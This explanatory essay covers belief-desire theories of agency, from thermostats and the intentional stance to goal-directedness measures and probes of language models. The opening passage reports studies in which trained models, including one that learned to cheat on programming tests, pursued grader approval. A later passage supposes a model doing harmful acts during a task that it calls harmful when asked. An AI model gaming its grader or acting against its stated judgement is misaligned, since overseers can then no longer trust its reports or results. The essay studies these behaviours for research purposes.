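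This test resembles devaluation, except that Højmark and colleagues changed a model's means-end beliefs, whereas Adams and Dickinson changed what a rat wanted. The late version behaved like an agent that wants the grader's approval and does whatever it believes will get that approval, which is close to Smith's definition of desire. The CoinRun agent showed no such sensitivity to what earned reward.

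The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the models' beliefs. It also doesn't show whether the late version wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its choices by 86 percentage points on average in one set of tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing that representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. Trained agents can thus come to pursue reward, but the CoinRun agent shows that they don't always do so.

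### Three kinds of error

Feedback control, active inference and reinforcement learning each explain behaviour using an error. Of these errors, the control error is closest to a desire because it directly drives actions that change the world, whereas a reward prediction error changes the agent and affects the world only through the agent's later actions. But a desire can last when the error is zero, so another part of each model is a better candidate for representing desire.

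| Error | What is compared | What changes | What is nearest to a desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control error | The reference value and the sensed value | The agent's output, and through it the world | The reference value |
| Sensory prediction error | The predicted input and the actual input | The prediction or, if its precision is high enough, the world | A high-precision prediction or, in models of decisions, the prior preference |
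| Reward prediction error | The reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of the present state | The stored values, and through them the policy | Whatever counts as reward or, in a trained agent, any goal it has come to represent |

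## When an artificial system can be said to have beliefs and desires

An engineer can find the part of a thermostat that holds its target temperature and change what the thermostat does by changing that value. People who agree about all the wiring can still disagree about whether the thermostat wants a warm room. *Realists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it contains the right internal states. *Interpretationists* hold that it has them if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough. People who use *as-if attribution* describe the system in the same terms but take no position on whether it really has beliefs and desires.

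The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) wrote in *True Believers* that, for a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has style, where the answer depends partly on what the questioner is interested in.

### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, discussed a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below its setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributed three beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

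John McCarthy claimed that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). McCarthy meant it partly as a provocation, and he agreed that nobody needs to mention beliefs to understand a thermostat. He considered an attribution of belief legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

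John McCarthy used his own heating system as an example. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Describing the devices as believing and trying let him list the possible faults without knowing how each one measured temperature.

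*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes three conditions that the realist Jerry Fodor places on beliefs and desires. The states must have content that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. The thermostat arguably meets the first two, since its reading can be wrong and the reading switches the heat on. It does badly on the third, because we expect someone who wants a warm room to combine that desire with other beliefs and, for example, shut the window, which the thermostat does not do.

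### The intentional stance

Dennett tried to combine realism and interpretationism. He thought that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that an observer can detect it only by using a particular strategy for prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
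4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The alternatives to the intentional stance are the *physical stance*, which relies on the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which relies on what a thing is designed to do. Most people take the design stance towards an alarm clock, since they can tell when it will ring without knowing what is inside. Dennett holds that any system is a true believer if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

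Dennett denied that a lectern has beliefs and desires because attributing them gives us no new predictions. The lectern seems to qualify because it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

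An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need the intentional stance to predict what it will do, and Robert Nozick suggested that people might be in the same position as the thermostat. If brilliant Martians could predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles, people might not be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success doesn't depend on their choice.

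Dennett's answer works well for people, whose behaviour is full of such patterns. A thermostat's behaviour has very few, and it isn't clear what its states are about, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different devices. Dennett imagined adding a camera that can spot shivering people, a microphone through which they can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the mechanism suit fewer other jobs, until it could hardly work anywhere except in heating a room. At that point, Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about heat. His view therefore places demands on what is inside a believer, which brings it closer to realism than it first appears.

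McCarthy had a similar expectation and compared finding a system's beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, so more than one set of beliefs might fit it. By McCarthy's criteria for a good attribution, the beliefs should be fairly consistent and change in response to observations, and the system should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. The attribution should also be economical, which excludes stones, since they don't change or behave, and would exclude the lectern too. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) adds that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world.

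### Reading a machine as an agent

More recent work tries to state exactly when a system fits a description in terms of beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with an observer who knows how a machine works inside. The observer imagines a world with hidden states and a reward, and interprets each internal state of the machine as a probability distribution over those hidden states. The interpretation has to pass two tests:

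- **Updating:** when an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes's rule gives.
- **Action:** the machine's output must be the best action for its current belief and the imagined reward.

One of their machines stores a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its credence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below about 0.119 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0. The machine outputs action 1, receives signal 1, and changes its number to 0.25. In the imagined world, that action leaves an even chance of each state, and signal 1 has a probability of 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes's rule therefore gives

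(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

and the machine has updated correctly. Biehl and Virgo show that it always does. It also passes the action test, because they built it from a known optimal solution to this problem.

The imagined world need not resemble the real one, and the machine never receives the reward. A machine can therefore pass both tests while being wrong about everything around it. That is reasonable, since a person with false beliefs can also reason consistently. But the tests are easy to pass trivially, since even a doorstop passes if the imagined world has only one state and one action.

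*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) attributes beliefs and desires to a system based only on its behaviour, meaning how likely it would be to take each action after any sequence of inputs. An attribution pairs an imagined environment with a *success event*, which may or may not occur at each step. Together, these represent what the system believes and wants. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once.

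A thermostat with two states, heating and resting, heats after its sensor signals "cold" and rests after it signals "warm". At least four attributions of beliefs and desires fit this behaviour.

| Attribution | Imagined environment | Success event |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | The sensor is accurate | The room is comfortable |
| Sabotage | The sensor is wired backwards | The room is uncomfortable |
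| Indifference | Any | Success is equally likely whatever the thermostat does |
| Obedience | Any | Success is possible only while the thermostat has never broken its rule |

Under the sabotage attribution, the thermostat takes "cold" to mean that the room is already warm, and turns on the heat to make it too hot. The indifference attribution fits any system because it treats all behaviours as equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial.

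The obedience attribution makes the thermostat's rule the *only* best policy, because one departure from the rule would end all chance of later success. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is uniquely best for some attribution and that no random system is. Suppose a different thermostat tosses a coin after "cold" to decide whether to heat. If heating gives a 0.9 chance of success and resting gives 0.7, tossing the coin gives 0.8, so always heating would be better. Tossing can be a best policy only if heating and resting are equally good, and then always heating would be just as good. There are exceptions if we compare an agent only with others that have the same limits. For example, an agent with a very poor memory can sometimes do best by acting at random.

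These theorems make it harder to find a distinctive behavior by which an observer could identify agents, since any deterministic device is the perfect agent for some goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which permissible attributions are better, and Dennett needed such a comparison to exclude the lectern.

The attributed beliefs can also be strange. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9, but the agent can't tell whether it did. If the first step succeeded, only action A will bring another success, and if it failed, only action B will bring a first one. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, which makes this certain, whereas choosing A leaves the probability at 0.9. An observer could conclude that the agent is sure the first step failed, although it probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that such attributed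 beliefs can always update by Bayes's rule if the observer also assumes at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. What the agent wants then affects the beliefs attributed to it, so beliefs and desires no longer have separate roles. The observer can restore ordinary updating by redefining the success event so that it happens at most once, but the agent's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

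### Separating goals from mistakes

The sabotage attribution explains ordinary behaviour with an opposite goal and an opposite belief. An observer can also combine an opposite goal with bad reasoning. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot separate an agent's goal from its errors in pursuing it using behaviour alone. They also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. One absurd explanation is that the player wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and makes them without error.

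Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume something about the agent. Dennett assumed that agents mostly believe the truth about what they have had a chance to observe, and that people want things like food, comfort and survival. These assumptions work for people and other animals because we know a lot about their needs. They are less helpful for a machine whose training may have given it unfamiliar goals.

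An observer who already knows an agent's goal can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine describes a method for this that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned into a general theorem. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure patients. It believes that treatment B has a 0.3 chance of curing any patient, and that treatment A works only in patients with a certain gene. An experimenter varies the proportion of patients who have the gene, and tells the agent the proportion each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the proportion reaches 0.5, the two treatments must seem equally good to it at 0.5. If x is the agent's estimate of A's chance of curing a patient with the gene, then 0.5 × x = 0.3, so x is 0.6.

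The result depends on knowing the agent's goal. If the agent also disliked A's side effects, it might value a cure by A only three-quarters as much as a cure by B. The same switch would then mean that x is 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3.

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent's choices reveal a causal model of whatever is relevant to its goal if the agent does nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes to its environment. Levine points out that their theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents this model. The theorem therefore justifies saying that a competent agent acts as if it had certain beliefs, but a realist would still have to examine the agent's internal workings to establish that it has them.

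Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour by assuming that the agent is close to optimal in an environment the observer understands. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise utility and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

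### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure of how strongly a system's behaviour supports attributing a proposed goal to it. The measure compares how well we can predict the behaviour by assuming that the system pursues the goal, perhaps imperfectly, with how well we can predict it by assuming that the system acts at random.

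In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and there is cheese at one end. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. To allow for mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider cheese-seekers of every level of competence and use the one that predicts best, which here goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. They score each hypothesis by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

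cheese-seeking: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

random movement: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoider a negative score instead. But one could not tell from the score alone whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and keeps choosing the wrong direction, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

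The score also depends on which goals the observer thinks to test. A mouse that always turned right would score 0 for seeking cheese but 0.69 for seeking the right-hand end. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin, is a real example. A low score may therefore mean only that the observer has tested the wrong goal. But any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

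Even an optimal agent scores low when its goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal agents on a grid and gradually enlarged the target area. The agents' scores for reaching it fell because more policies would have reached it anyway. A low score therefore can't show that a system has no goal, though a high score is good evidence that its success was no accident.

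### Language agents and theories of belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether *language agents* have beliefs and desires. These systems combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text and returns the relevant parts to the model. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed a group of them in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans in response.

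Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare such agents with the leading theories of belief and desire.

| Theory | What it requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional, without feelings | Dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy the agent's desires if its beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that makes sense as rational, given certain beliefs and desires | Yes |
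| Representational | Stored representations with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
| Dispositional, with feelings | Dispositions to have conscious experiences as well | Only borderline cases of belief if they are not conscious |
| Pleasure-based | A disposition to feel pleasure | No desires if they are not conscious |
| Based on human psychology | States that work as beliefs and desires do in human minds | Perhaps not |

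They think that language agents meet Fodor's conditions especially clearly. An agent's memory contains English sentences about what it has seen and what it wants, and these sentences affect what it does. BDI programs also store explicit goals, but the household robot could use only the plans in its library. A language agent can invent new ways to achieve its goal, which brings it closer to Smith's definition of desire.

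Role play is one reason to doubt that such agents have desires. An actor playing Othello doesn't want to kill anyone, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot that seems to want something is better understood as playing a character. If someone edited the party planner's description so that it wanted to prevent the party, the same language model would start trying to prevent it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the desire belongs to the whole agent, including its stored text, not just to the language model. Editing the text would then change what the agent wants, as turning a dial changes a thermostat's target. The comparison with an actor is also imperfect, because an actor wants other things offstage, while the Smallville agent does nothing outside its role. This reply is less convincing for an ordinary chatbot that adopts a goal for one conversation and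 drops it in the next.

Apparent beliefs and desires may also be too unstable to count as real ones. We expect a desire to persist and to influence behaviour across many situations. If a small change in wording reverses the desire expressed in a model's output, there may be no lasting state behind either answer. Stored text gives a language agent some stability, but the model must still interpret that text each time.

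A stored sentence might also have no effect. The Smallville agent might have planned a party even without the sentence that stated its goal, because the other sentences in its memory made a party the most likely continuation of the story. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence, or by replacing it with a different goal, and checking whether the agent's plans change accordingly. Fodor's third condition needs this kind of test, because having readable sentences in memory doesn't establish that everyday psychology is true of an agent.

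### What models choose, say and do

Some researchers look for desires in a model's choices. In a 2025 study, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Coherence matters because representation theorems require it to assign utilities to preferences.

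Such a fit supports describing the model as if it had desires. A model that consulted stored values would give coherent answers, but so might one that repeated the rankings most common in its training text without caring about any of the outcomes. Choosing an outcome also did nothing to bring it about.

The format of the questions can also affect the utilities assigned to a model. Suppose a model always picks whichever outcome is listed first. If researchers ask every question in both orders and average the answers, each outcome wins half the time and gets the same utility. The model then looks indifferent, although it may have no attitude to either outcome. A stricter test would describe the same outcomes in different words, let the model decline to choose, and check whether the ranking stays the same. A stable ranking would show that the utilities reflect more than the wording of the questions,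 though the model might still not act on it.

A model's statements about an act could also conflict with its behavior. For example, it might take a harmful action during a task but classify such actions as harmful when researchers ask about them separately.

A model that says an act is harmful but does it anyway to finish a task may still believe what it says. According to the Humean theory, believing that an act is harmful does not motivate an agent that has no desire to avoid harm, and a strong desire to finish the task could outweigh a weak desire to avoid it. Alternatively, the belief may play no part in the task because the model expresses it only when asked. In either case, an observer who inferred from the model's answers that it strongly desires to avoid harm would predict its behaviour wrongly, and interpretationists would count this heavily against the attribution. Dennett accepted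 that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have, and the same could be true of a model whose words and actions conflict.

### Looking inside a model

Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with a search for internal representations. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy. These changes alter the appearance of the task but not its difficulty, so the result is some evidence of a stable goal.

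The model also handled means and ends well when a locked door blocked the way, fetching the key and reaching the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it had a weak desire for keys or a false belief that the key would help.

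To look for beliefs, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The better type of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of squares. Its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by fewer than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

Arghal and colleagues then used these decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal. This is a promising way to separate goals from mistakes, because it measures beliefs independently of behaviour. But the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong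 move could easily be right on a map that is off by a square or two.

Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which treated only the most likely square as the one the model believed in. When they allowed several likely squares, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more squares presumably also makes any given move more likely to count as correct.

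Another set of probes tested for plans. Just before the model made its first move, they predicted that move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model began to reason, they predicted all of its first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have had a rough idea of its route before it wrote any reasoning.

These results fit beliefs and intentions better than desires. If the goal square's location can be read from the model with a probe, the model has something like a belief about where that square is. The evidence that the model wanted to get there still comes from its instructions and its moves.

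It is also uncertain whether the decoded states affect the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model output its move. Changing a single layer in the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use in that form.

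Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 comes closer to the evidence a realist needs, since suppressing the model's representation of its grader changed how it behaved. A more demanding test would replace one goal with another inside a model and leave its beliefs unchanged. If the replaced state was a desire, the model should start using whatever it knows to reach the new goal, including means it never needed for the old one.

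## What belief-desire models leave out

When a belief-desire model doesn't explain someone's action, a defender of the model can usually add another belief or desire. Suppose a man turns down a well-paid job that he seemed to want. Perhaps he wanted even more to annoy his father. This explanation is useful if it predicts something else, for example that he will take the job once his father stops caring about it. But a theorist could also say simply that he had a strong desire to turn the job down, and could have explained his accepting it in the same way. A model that allows such additions without limit fits every possible action, so no evidence could count against it.

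Paul Churchland proposed a law of action that says, roughly, that people do what they believe is the best way to get what they want, as long as they know how, are able to, and have no "overriding want". In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson objected that we can't tell which want is overriding except by seeing which one the person acts on. McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, similarly complains that philosophers use the concept of desire indiscriminately.

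A defender of the belief-desire model can add curiosity as one more desire, and this addition is testable because we can measure what people will give up to learn something useless. Habits and intentions are harder to fit into the model. Habit can lead an agent to act regardless of what it now wants, and an intention can settle a choice between two things that the agent wants equally.

### The agent's own part in acting

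Davidson's best-known problem case is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have given him a reason for it, but he didn't let go intentionally.

Davidson thought it wouldn't help to require that the climber's desire and belief first cause a further desire to loosen his grip, because we would still have to say how the first two states caused the new desire and how the new desire caused his grip to loosen. Nerves could have intervened at either point. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causal route.

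Such *deviant causal chains* can also run outside the agent. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the gunshot panics some wild pigs, which trample the target to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent's reasoning laid out, and a death caused by stampeding pigs clearly fails that condition. The climber's case is harder because the deviation occurs inside him.

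Some causal theorists answer that a desire must guide a movement as well as start it. If the climber were letting go on purpose and the rope caught on his glove, he would shake it free, but a nervous spasm would include no such correction. This is a good answer, and researchers could test it much as Powers tested which variable a person controls. It works less well for actions too quick to correct, such as snapping one's fingers. But the answer adds a condition on how desires produce movements, so the climber example still shows that a list of beliefs and desires is not enough.

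A programmer can more easily specify the right causal route from goal to action. Suppose a robot has the goal of getting rid of a heavy crate and a plan to open its gripper. Processing the goal and the plan overheats the robot's computer, the power fails, and the gripper opens. The program's log would show that the interpreter never ran the plan. People have no such log, and neither does a neural network whose designers don't know how it selects its actions.

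Even when a desire causes an action in the normal way, the agent may wish that it hadn't. Harry Frankfurt (1971) compared addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always gives in. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt explained the difference using *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins.

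Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt thought that only wanting to be moved by a desire was essential to being a person.

Adding second-order desires stays within the belief-desire model and makes new predictions. If someone offered the addicts a pill that removed the craving, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing one would refuse. Jeffrey's theory can represent the difference, because "I crave the drug" is a proposition and can have a desirability of its own. Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the addict's own position better than his craving does. He suggested looking at what a person values rather than what he merely wants. Frankfurt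 held that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question about it arises. This describes people who have made up their minds, but it doesn't explain what gives the commitment its authority.

David Velleman drew a more general conclusion in 1992, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. An agent can apparently disown any of the attitudes that cause an action. Velleman inferred that the standard causal story, in which attitudes cause movements, describes defective actions at best and leaves out the agent's participation. He looked for an attitude that an agent could not disown, and chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman appeals instead to *self-governing policies*, which settle what a person will treat as a reason when deliberating. For instance, an addict might have a policy of giving his craving no weight. *Agency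 and Alienation* recommends rejecting the standard story altogether, arguing that we should look for agents in the world they inhabit and not among the workings of their minds.

Alfred Mele defends the standard story. Desires don't deliberate or decide, as agents do, so no desire could be the agent. In his view the agent is the human being, who takes part in every action, though sometimes defectively. This seems right about the unwilling addict, since he is the one who phones the dealer. He still differs from the willing addict, but second-order desires or policies can describe the difference. Policies are especially easy to test, because they should affect a person's planning even when he has no craving. Someone with a policy against the drug, for example, would leave it out of his monthly budget.

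### Acting against one's judgement

In an essay on weakness of will, Davidson imagined getting comfortable in bed and then remembering that he hadn't brushed his teeth. He judges it better, all things considered, to stay in bed, but he wearily gets up and brushes them. The example shows that weakness of will need not involve giving in to pleasure. Acting this way seems to conflict with two plausible principles: that people want most what they judge best, and that they do what they want most if they can.

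Davidson kept both principles. He distinguished judging that staying in bed is better *given all the considerations* from judging unconditionally that it is better. The weak-willed person makes the conditional judgement but not the unconditional one. A simpler solution is to give up the first principle and allow the strength of a desire to differ from the agent's judgement of its worth. This is the obvious reply to McGinn, who regards weakness of will as a counterexample to the view that people always act on their desires. But the reply explains little if the only evidence that a desire was stronger is that the agent acted on it.

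The psychologist George Ainslie offered a way to predict the change in strength. In a simple version of his theory, we divide a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a runner can enjoy a night out on Friday, worth 6, or rest and run a good race on Sunday, worth 10.

| Day | Night out | Good race | Stronger desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 | 10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.4 | Race |
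| Wednesday | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | Equal |
| Friday | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 | Night out |

If she discounted by a constant 10% a day, the race would always be worth more to her. Under Ainslie's formula, her preference reverses after Wednesday, so on Monday she has a reason to promise her coach that she will stay at home. The formula therefore yields predictions that we wouldn't get by positing a hidden desire to go out. It doesn't represent what she judges best on Friday. If she goes out while still believing that she should rest, a model has to represent that judgement separately. If she had also resolved on Monday to stay in, her weakness may be that she reconsiders too readily, as Richard Holton has argued, and then the model has to represent intentions too.

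Actions that express an emotion raise a different problem. In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse described people who act out of emotion, with no further aim, such as someone who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a woman she hates, even though she doesn't believe this will hurt the woman. A Humean can say that she wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that moving her hand a certain way will do it, much as Sinhababu explains why an angry person kicks a table.

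When someone damages a photograph of a woman she hates, a desire to damage it and beliefs about how to do so explain how she carries out the action, but not why hatred should make her want to. If we add a desire to hurt the woman, we should expect her to lose interest in the photograph as soon as she sees a way to do real harm, yet she may be horrified by that idea. A more informative explanation is that hatred produces desires aimed at things that stand for its object. This is compatible with the Humean theory, since a desire still moves her, but the emotion explains much of her action.

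Tamar Gendler describes a visitor to the glass walkway that extends over the rim of the Grand Canyon. The visitor may be sure that the walkway is safe and still tremble and edge backwards. A belief that it is unsafe would explain the trembling, but it should also lead her to warn her children off the walkway or refuse to buy a ticket, and she does neither. In 2008 Gendler proposed that the visitor has an *alief*, an automatic response that combines how something appears (the drop looks deep), a feeling (it feels dangerous) and a readiness to act (she is ready to step back).

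Critics doubt that alief is a new kind of mental state, since it could be an ordinary perception, fear and impulse that often occur together. Either way, a model has to include a response that persists despite evidence of safety. The stored values of a model-free learner are similarly slow to respond to new information.

### Emotions as signals about beliefs and desires

The usual belief-desire model explains actions, but beliefs and desires may also explain feelings. Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, proposes that a core group of emotions come from two mechanisms built into the brain. One compares each new belief with existing beliefs, and the other compares it with existing desires. They produce signals when they detect a match or a conflict, and Reisenzein identifies the emotions with these signals. Like a sensation, a signal has a kind and an intensity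 but no sentence-like content.

In Reisenzein's example, Mary wants a politician called Schroiber to become chancellor. Her desire has a strength of 50 on a scale from −100 to 100, and her credence that he will win is 0.05. Suppose that a loss for Schroiber is as bad for Mary as a win is good, and that her brother has the same credence but opposes Schroiber as strongly as she supports him. The simplest version of Reisenzein's formulas gives the following intensities, with surprise measured from 0 to 1.

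| | Mary | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | Hope: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | Fear: 2.5 |
| Schroiber wins | Happiness: 50; surprise: 0.95 | Unhappiness: 50; surprise: 0.95 |
| Schroiber loses | Unhappiness: 50; disappointment: 2.5; surprise: 0.05 | Happiness: 50; relief: 2.5; surprise: 0.05 |

If Mary's credence had been 0.9, a defeat would have caused disappointment of 45. Reisenzein reports an experiment, run with Junge, in which people won or lost money in lotteries. Their ratings of surprise, disappointment and relief supported the predictions, even for individual participants.

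The theory also explains why people who value their health highly seldom feel joy at the thought of it. Their desire to be healthy was fulfilled long ago, and the comparison applies only to new beliefs. This is harder to explain with a rival theory, on which an emotion requires a belief that something is good for oneself. Mary also doesn't have to think "one of my desires has been fulfilled" before she can be happy. This is an advantage because small children show pleasure and surprise, but seem to acquire the concepts of belief and desire only between the ages of three and five.

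According to Reisenzein, the signals direct attention to the news that caused them and help the system discard false beliefs and satisfied desires. Displeasure also produces a desire to end it. This new desire usually supports the original one but is not directed at the same aim, which could explain why a man worried about his debts might either pay them or get drunk.

The walkway is a difficult case for the theory. If the visitor's credence that she will fall is one in a billion and her aversion to falling has the maximum strength of 100, her fear should have an intensity of 0.0000001. Reisenzein allows for emotions about imagined events, but he notes the model would need an additional store for things the agent merely supposes. It would also need a rule for when an imagined event is frightening enough to affect behaviour, since reading about a fall rarely makes people grab a railing.

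Grief is another difficulty, because it can last for months after the belief that caused it has stopped being new. A defender could say that each reminder of the loss, such as an empty chair, produces a new belief that conflicts with the same desire, but people also grieve when nothing reminds them. And if an addict can want a drug without liking it, getting what one wants doesn't always produce pleasure, although the second mechanism implies that it should.

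Designers disagree about whether artificial agents need emotions. In *Behavior Anticipation Based on Beliefs, Desires and Emotions*, Florea and Kalisz (2004) add emotions to a BDI agent, where they influence how it plans and revises its beliefs and desires. Davis and Gwatkin (2010), in *robo-CAMAL*, think that theories of emotion are too disorganised to guide design and that most intelligent machines don't need emotion. Their robot instead attaches numbers to its beliefs, goals and plans. When a behaviour achieves a goal, the robot raises the value of using that behaviour for that goal in similar circumstances, and it lowers the value when the behaviour fails. These numbers serve some of the functions that Reisenzein assigns to emotional signals, so the dispute is partly about what to call an emotion.

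### Where goals come from

The household robot got its goal of cleaning the kitchen from its owner. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) distinguish goals from *motivations* to explain how an agent could form goals of its own. Greed is a motivation rather than a goal because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Their agent has a fixed set of motivations whose strengths can vary. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also has a store of possible goals, from which it adopts the set that would do most to satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has. It can drop goals in a similar way.

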